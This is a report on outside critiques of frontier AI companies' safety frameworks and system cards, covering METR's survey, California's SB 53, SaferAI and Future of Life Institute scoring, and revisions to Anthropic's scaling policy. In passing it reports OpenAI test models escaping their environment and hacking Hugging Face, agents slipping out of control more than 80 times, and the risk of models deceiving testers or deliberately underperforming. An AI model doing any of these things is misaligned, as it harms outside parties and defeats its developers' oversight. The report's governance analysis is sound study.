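# Outside critiques of frontier AI safety frameworks and system cards: what they found and how developers responded

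## What safety frameworks and system cards promise, and who checks them from outside

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of document about severe risks. A safety framework is a standing policy on how a developer will test its models for dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do when it finds them. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards it put in place. The system card should include enough evidence for readers to tell whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. Since 2023, independent researchers, rating organisations, watchdog groups and journalists have compared the two and reported vague thresholds, missing evidence, contradictions and unannounced changes.

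### From test result to release decision

The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The frameworks most often addressed the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

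OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls its upper thresholds High and Critical. In the version that METR surveyed, a model reaches High for biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021.

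Suppose OpenAI tests a new model by giving laboratory-planning tasks to two groups of novices, and the group allowed to use the model does far better than the group without it. Staff then have to decide whether the gap amounts to "meaningful" assistance. If they decide it does, the model has crossed the High threshold, and OpenAI has committed not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The safeguards might be filters that block questions about pathogens, plus tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any filter. Once the company judges the safeguards good enough, it releases the model and publishes a system card describing the tests, the safeguards and its decision on the threshold. The Critical threshold covers worse cases, such as a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous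 new agent. For such models, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it tools, letting it try many times, or using a version trained not to refuse. If testers ask once and the model refuses, they learn very little about its abilities. The model then falls below the threshold, so the framework requires no safeguards and no delay to its release. METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

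The word "meaningful" is vague too. METR cites OpenAI's description of deep research, its tool for long research tasks, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats before OpenAI added safeguards. That puts the tool below the threshold, but readers outside the company cannot tell how far below. There is also no agreement on where the threshold should be, since METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that no consensus exists on what level of risk is acceptable. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can detect a breach by comparing a score with the threshold, but this helps only if the benchmark measures the danger in question.

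### From voluntary promises to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The UK government announced at the time that companies without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

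*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, is stronger than one might expect of a voluntary pledge. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they would in the extreme case "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to tell the public how they carried this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial information so sensitive that the harm would outweigh the benefit to society. They could change their approach later if they published their reasons. The text names nobody to decide whether a company has kept its word, and sets no consequence if it has not.

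Two later sets of rules turned parts of this into obligations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers for each danger, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

The other is the California law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties, by the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must:

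- write and publish a safety framework, and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish, no later than a new model's release, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played (a system card will do);
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
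- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how the developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption covers only statements, so a developer that misreads its own framework in good faith could still breach the law by not following it.

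SB 53 leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project: "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The law defines a catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) and lists ten subjects on which a developer must describe its approach, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties. It sets no threshold and prescribes no test, and on its face it does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. A company may weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a reason.

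Penalties scale with severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The act does not define what counts as one violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill and also removed assessments of internal use from what companies must publish. Forlini still gave the maximum as $1 million in September 2026.

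People disagree about whether this design is a weakness. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that companies which write their own rules and judge their own performance will drift towards the weakest rules, because a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. She compares the $1 million ceiling with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. She also quotes a contrary view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. Ball's point is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let each company decide whether it has met the thresholds it chose, which Gallagher also objects to. She proposes a system modelled on financial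 accounting, where a body independent of the companies writes the standards and a regulator oversees that body. She thinks audits alone would achieve little, because an auditor who checks a company against an empty framework will find that it complied.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to disclose this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. OpenAI disclosed it anyway.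 Newsom has since ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's September 2026 article, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

### Who reads the documents, and what they can see

Most critics work from public documents. Independent analysts such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compare what a system card contains with what the framework called for. Rating organisations score many companies' frameworks against one list of criteria, which makes it easier to see what a single framework leaves out. Watchdog groups track changes over time, since an unannounced edit is visible only to someone who kept the earlier version. One such group, The Midas Project, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that lists changes to company policies and alleged violations of them. The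 Midas Project is also a campaigning organisation with an interest in finding breaches, which is a reason to check its interpretations against the documents.

Journalists can get answers on the record. The Midas Project made the first complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so a critic whose complaint leads to one may not learn of it for months.

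Legislators mostly read the public text too, but they can change the law, and SB 53 lets them see a little more. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, and from January 2027 each must produce a yearly summary with the names removed. The public cannot obtain the reports themselves because the act exempts them from the state's public-records law. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

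A state prosecutor can demand information that these readers cannot see, though companies do not always provide it. The California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office had served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. By November the state had sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI had also admitted something to the office that readers of system cards could not have learned, which was that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

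All the critics above except the prosecutor produce outside critique, which is criticism by people independent of the developer who use only published documents. In an invited review, a developer gives an independent body confidential information or access to its models, and the body reports what it finds. An invited reviewer can check whether a safeguard exists and works, while an outside critic can usually show only that the system card does not mention one. The developer may never have built the safeguard, or may just not have written it down. But invited reviewers depend on the developer for access, and often for permission to publish details. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for independent third-party assessments of AI risks, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

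### How to judge a critique and the response to it

A developer's reaction to an outside critique is a poor guide to whether it is accurate or whether it raises an important issue, so it helps to ask the same questions about every critique.

1. Was the critique correct on the published text? This means reading the framework as it stood on the day of the release, since a later edit can make a sound complaint look mistaken. Some wording really does bear two readings. No independent body settles such disputes before a model ships, and afterwards a court would do so only if the Attorney General sued.
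2. Did it bear on a safety decision, or only on wording? In the biology example, a mislabelled chart that leaves the verdict unchanged is a matter of wording. A missing elicitation step is not, because better testing might have moved the model from below High to above it, and OpenAI would then have owed safeguards before release.
3. What did the developer do next? It may do nothing, dispute the critique, explain itself without changing anything, correct the document, or change its practice, for example by running the missing test or delaying a release.

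The responses in the third question are ordered from weakest to strongest, but correcting a document needs to be distinguished carefully from changing practice. A developer that falls short of its framework can improve its conduct or rewrite the framework to match what it was already doing. Either change removes the contradiction that the critic found, but only improving the conduct makes anyone safer.

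A change that follows a critique may have happened anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so one would expect a revised version some months after a complaint even if the complaint had never been made. Developers also rewrite policies because the old tests are no longer adequate for a new model, a law is about to take effect, a competitor has acted, or their own staff have objected in private.

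On 3 August 2026 the chief executive of Hugging Face, which had been the victim of a break-in, called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, becoming the first major developer to seek a change to the law. The appeal may have hastened OpenAI's request or made no difference to it, since OpenAI had other possible reasons to act. The break-in alone would have given it enough reason. The Next Web also describes a lobbying strategy in which OpenAI backs compatible state laws as a route to a national standard, and the company had already supported bills in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than California's.

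Better evidence of a critic's influence would be a developer naming the critic in its change log, or fixing the exact sentence the critic quoted within days and outside its normal revision cycle. But developers have reasons not to credit critics, especially now that admitting a breach could expose them to a penalty, so a missing acknowledgement is only weak evidence that the critic had no influence.

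## Organisations that score the frameworks

### The first comparisons with ordinary risk management

Soon after Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected to its whole approach in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. Risk managers in established high-risk industries first decide what probability of a given amount of harm they will accept, then work out which safeguards would keep the risk below that limit. Campos wanted AI companies to set similar numerical limits. He thought Anthropic could not rule out a 1% chance of human extinction from models at ASL-3, the third risk level in its policy, so "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling". He also asked companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to explain at the start of each one that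 it was voluntary. He granted that much of the work behind the policies would be useful as detail within the risk-management practices that other fields already had.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared company policy with UK government guidance. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh listed six problems, including that developers classify their own models. Kasirzadeh wanted a way to hold developers responsible for misclassification, especially for rating a dangerous model too low. Kasirzadeh proposed revising the frameworks with a wider range of experts, adding separate frameworks for catastrophic risk, or building the frameworks into regulation. California later took the regulatory approach with SB 53.

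By 2024 people were also proposing ways to grade the documents. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* proposed nine criteria, including clarity and robustness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that neither proposal included actual grades, and that companies can't tell from a criterion like "robustness" what they would have to write to satisfy it.

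### How SaferAI turns a framework into a percentage

SaferAI first rated the frameworks in October 2024, on a five-point scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was far from a strong grade, which required a score above 4. SaferAI reviewed the frameworks again in 2025 with a much more detailed scheme. Campos told Semafor that writing plans down had been a big step for many companies, but that many of the plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

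Stelling and colleagues, all SaferAI staff, applied this scheme to the twelve companies with a published framework. It has 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it would notice new ones;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would tell it that a model needs stronger safeguards;
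- risk treatment: what the safeguards are, and how the company checks that they work;
- risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who audits the result.

For each criterion, a scorer picks one of seven values from 0% to 100%. 0% means the subject is absent from the framework, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will".

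One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words. Amazon's framework has no passage on risk tolerance, but it does define capability thresholds, which it describes as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model whose expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The scorers treated this as an implicit risk tolerance and gave it 25%. They recommended that Amazon state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep this separate from the capability that serves as a warning sign.

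Two companion criteria cover whether the tolerance includes probabilities and whether it is fully numerical. Amazon scored zero on both, so its average for defining a tolerance was 8%. That average was weighted into its scores of 16% for risk analysis and evaluation and 18% overall. When the weights are multiplied together, the first criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score, so Amazon's 25% on it added about 0.6 of a percentage point. Amazon could raise its overall score to about 24%, level with the company in third place, without changing its models or safeguards. It would need to add a paragraph giving an acceptable probability and severity of harm for each danger, and the scorers would have to give it full marks on all three criteria.

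On the same first criterion, Meta got 75% for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% for setting a misuse limit of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it set no equivalent limit for loss of control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10%, because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Meta's 75% looks generous, because readers can't tell from a list of outcomes whether Meta would accept a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of them.

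### What the twelve frameworks lacked

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Then came the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), the South Korean company Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

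No company scored well on risk tolerance overall, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. None had stated an acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, although Campos had asked for roughly that two years earlier. No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but OpenAI dropped it from the later version.

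Protection against loss of control was the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for describing the qualities that safeguards should ensure, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models are safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved research problem. Even so, outsiders can't judge how prepared these companies are for the risk that some researchers consider the most severe.

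The scoring also takes account of how firm the conditions for a halt are, which METR's count of frameworks with such conditions does not. No company scored more than 50% for a commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Amazon promised not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it did not promise to stop developing one, and some of its wording covers only public deployment. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which affects how much an invited review can tell the public.

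A fixed list of criteria makes weakened wording easier to spot. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. Google DeepMind had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI speeding up AI research enough to cross its threshold. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI also marked Anthropic down for narrowing a security standard a week before releasing a model that needed to meet it. Some of these edits may have been sensible, but readers cannot easily tell without change logs.

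### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

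Seven outside experts then graded the companies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger and the Oxford AI governance researcher Robert Trager. Each read the evidence in the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter grade, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C+ is 2.3, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

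The table compares this edition with the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index framework grade, Winter 2025 | Index framework grade, Summer 2026 | Index overall, Winter 2025 | Index overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
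| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | F | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | no framework | not graded | F | not graded | 0.33 |

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because a 0.03 drop in its score took it across a grade boundary, though one passage of the Summer edition still gives the grade as C+. xAI's drop was much larger and has identifiable causes. Reviewers gave the company an F for current harms after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale, and they found "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous abilities. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey. Some of the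 changes among lower-ranked companies may come from the index itself, which gained a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

The reviewers' main finding on frameworks in Summer 2026 was that the leading companies had retreated. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making action depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers and outside checks on procedure. The grades have no fixed weights or published breakdown, so readers can't tell how much the retreat counted against that detail, and could easily mistake the higher grade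 for a firmer commitment to pausing.

The reviewers found that thresholds are still rarely numerical and that independent oversight is weak. Their recommendations are specific enough for anyone to check later:

- Anthropic should restore its commitment to pause and adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk.
- OpenAI should stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews test results and safeguards, and should assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use begins.
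- Google DeepMind should appoint an executive risk officer and make clear which body can halt a deployment without the approval of the chief executive's team.
- Meta should set up audits of its framework.
- xAI should connect its thresholds to decisions about release, since no procedure currently does so.
- DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral should publish a framework.

Outside the framework domain, the reviewers noted that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model's help.

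### Where the two rankings agree

Both organisations put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI last among the five companies with frameworks that they both assessed. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks in both editions. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% for safety practices in general.

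Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice to score only explicit commitments in the framework. Meta's contains worked-out threat scenarios and more detail on monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two assessments also credit work such as safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger. This explains the overall rankings, but it is a weaker explanation for the index's separate grade for frameworks, which covers roughly the same ground as SaferAI's score. For that grade, the index's reviewers must have given weight to different passages. They praised Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to a recognised scale from the research organisation RAND and criticised Meta for its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks.

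The agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence than it looks. For the framework domain, the Institute took its four indicators from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, and its own panel did only the grading. If SaferAI overlooked a passage or asked the wrong question, the panel could easily have repeated the mistake.

### Would other graders give the same marks?

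At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent with each other, but it doesn't show how another group would score the same text. Stelling and colleagues publish their quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

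The paper reports some scores inconsistently. For the internal audit that G42 promises, it gives 10% in one place, 25% in another and 50% in its full score table. Microsoft gets both 50% and 75% on the same criterion. In risk analysis and evaluation, OpenAI leads Meta by 28% to 27% in the main results, but Meta leads by 30% to 25% in the full table. One company summary praises Google DeepMind for naming its safety councils, although the paper states elsewhere that the current framework no longer names them. These discrepancies mostly cancel out in the overall scores, which differ by no more than one point between the two tables. The broad tiers therefore look sound, but the one-point leads of Anthropic over OpenAI and Meta over Google DeepMind mean very little.

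SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The authors disclose this, and the result has an innocent explanation, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will probably write the sort of document SaferAI thinks companies should write. But this makes G42's rank poor evidence that its framework is better by any other standard.

Agreement between reviewers is harder to check in the index because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages. A C could mean that everyone chose C or that some chose B and others D. The comments show that reviewers sometimes differed. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

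### Paper, practice and the cost of disclosure

Stelling and colleagues say that they score only documents, so a company with strong private practices and a thin framework will score too low, and a company that breaks its promises will score too high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. xAI still received 75%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to report publicly on risk. The scores also reflect whether a process exists but not whether it is any good, so a company can do well for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

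The scores for information security raise a similar difficulty. Amazon came first with 74%, largely because it wrote nearly three pages about the security of its cloud business, including the encryption standards. xAI got zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The scores would be the same if xAI had excellent security and had chosen not to describe it, though Amazon may well have the better security.

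The index comes closer to measuring what companies do, because its risk-assessment domain covers tests they have run and its current-harms domain covers benchmark results and incidents. Its reviewers still depend mostly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A few indicators measure something other than safety practice, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, or whether it answered the institute's own survey. A developer could reasonably decline to do either without being any less safe.

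Both systems usually reward companies for writing more, but they penalise particular admissions. SaferAI's first ratings covered system cards and research papers as well as frameworks, and the team narrowed the scope partly because companies that published a lot had an unfair advantage. In the Summer 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use of its models, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers were right to object, because the order matters a great deal if a model is dangerous before release. But a company that did the same thing and kept quiet would have escaped that criticism. SB 53 makes the problem worse, because a precise commitment earns a better score from SaferAI but also gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce.

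Publishing a framework makes little difference to grades at the bottom of the index's scale. xAI received a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, received a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams.

### Is aviation the right comparison?

SaferAI's criteria come from fields with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents and can estimate the chance of many failures from records. Nobody has comparable records for an AI system helping to cause a pandemic. A company that wrote "less than one in a million per year" would raise its score, but it might have no sound way of arriving at the number.

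The peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get by copying its peers' best commitments, helps separate fair complaints from unfair ones. In governance the ceiling is 75%, against a median of 20%. Every bank has a board, risk officers and internal auditors, so a developer without them can't blame immature science. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 28% and the median 17%, which suggests that suitable methods may not exist yet. A low score there is more a reason to fund research, and perhaps to build more slowly, than a sign that one company is negligent. One weakness of the ceiling is that 24 of the 65 best answers come from companies outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capability. Those companies may find it easy to make ambitious promises because nobody expects their models to reach the thresholds soon.

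The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, it examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concluded that all five failed to meet even the baseline expected in mature fields. MIRI thinks those fields have an easier job, because their worst accidents fall far short of extinction and a reactor or an aeroplane cannot actively undermine its own inspection. A developer that promises to act when a test shows a model is dangerous is relying on the test to detect the danger, but a model capable of deceiving its testers might pass.

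This second difference is a gap in the scoring. SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% for its account of elicitation, but that score reflects how well the company matches a human attacker's effort, and readers can learn little from it about a model that deliberately underperforms. The companies have since replaced all five documents MIRI examined, so its verdicts on particular passages are out of date, though its general argument doesn't depend on them. MIRI counted Google DeepMind's framework among the two stronger ones based on a version that still contained the doubling example and the named councils.

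Developers have argued against this kind of standard. Cohere's framework sets aside the risks of radiological and nuclear weapons and of self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of them lack mature methods and clear threat models. SaferAI gave Cohere 10% for justifying its exclusions, because it did not explain how it had reached the decision or what would change its mind. Cohere came last partly because of this disagreement about which dangers are real, and partly because its framework lacks defined thresholds and most of the governance that SaferAI looks for.

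Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, explaining the third version of the company's policy in February 2026, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. He has a point, because staff who know that a positive finding will stop a launch have a reason to avoid making one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. Both arguments support some flexibility about when to pause, but they do much less to explain why a company would leave out who makes the decision or refuse to let an outside evaluator publish its findings.

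## Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024–2026

Karnofsky was defending the largest of several rewrites of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps the old ones online, so anyone can check a complaint about a change by comparing the two versions.

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, above all those that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

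### Version 2.0 takes out the numbers

Anthropic announced version 2.0 on 15 October 2024 and called it "more flexible and nuanced". The changelog in the current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that most of the flexibility came from relaxing or removing numerical requirements. The 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months, and version 2.0 allowed six. Anthropic had also promised to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger level. Version 2.0 instead required only that testers match the effort of a realistic attacker and estimate informally how much further training would add. The board no longer approved the tests in advance. Instead, staff would write a case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the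 employee in charge of the policy, would judge it.

SaferAI responded with *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* and cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 on its five-point scale. It objected that Anthropic now described what its tests and safeguards should achieve, without the details outsiders would need to check them. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made a similar complaint and added that Anthropic should have said more plainly that the update weakened the policy.

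On the day of release, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) compared the two texts in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and singled out the word "routinely". Anthropic said it would routinely check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, but it did not say how often it would check. If it checked after five and a half months, found that nothing was due, and checked again two months later, the gap would already be seven and a half months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the text did mean at least every six months. Version 2.1, published five months later, still contained the word "routinely".

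Commenters on the post also checked SaferAI's claim item by item. They found the new policy vaguer overall, but not weaker everywhere. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons had barely changed. The ASL-3 security standard was no weaker, and one commenter noted that it stated more clearly which attackers Anthropic had to keep out.

The threshold for autonomous AI rose the most. Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could complete more than half of a class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Under version 2.0, that result only led to more testing. ASL-3 security became mandatory when a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or when AI progress doubled in speed. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024,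 the product of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Stein-Perlman calculated that if computing power kept growing at its normal rate, the other two factors would have to improve 2.7 times as fast as usual to reach that pace.

Anthropic had some good reasons for rewriting the policy. It had found that a three-month testing cycle led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, and that nobody knew enough to justify a precise buffer. In the same notice, Anthropic also admitted to four lapses under the 2023 policy. One round of tests was three days late, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The new policy doubled the interval and dropped the buffer, so neither lapse would be a breach in future. More seriously, some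 tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In that case Anthropic changed its practice and began tracking the gaps.

The fourth concerned a set of autonomy tasks that Anthropic had replaced without updating the policy. Stein-Perlman had raised those tasks with Anthropic staff, which may have helped prompt the admission. He had also accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold, but he withdrew the accusation after another reader checked the original wording. I can find no later edit that addresses SaferAI's main complaint, and version 3.0 went further in the direction SaferAI disliked.

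### Two changes in spring 2025

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to stay a level ahead of its own models and "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This would keep it from writing the rules for a dangerous model when that model was already finished and awaiting release. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In the policy's changelog, reprinted in the current edition, it disclosed the decision and explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new promise to reconsider every threshold whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but did not mention the promise it had dropped.

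Outside readers seem to have missed this for nearly two months. In late May, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported it in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic employee replied online that the ASL-4 thresholds were in the policy and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. One critic apologised and withdrew the accusation, while others asked where to find the ASL-4 safeguards.

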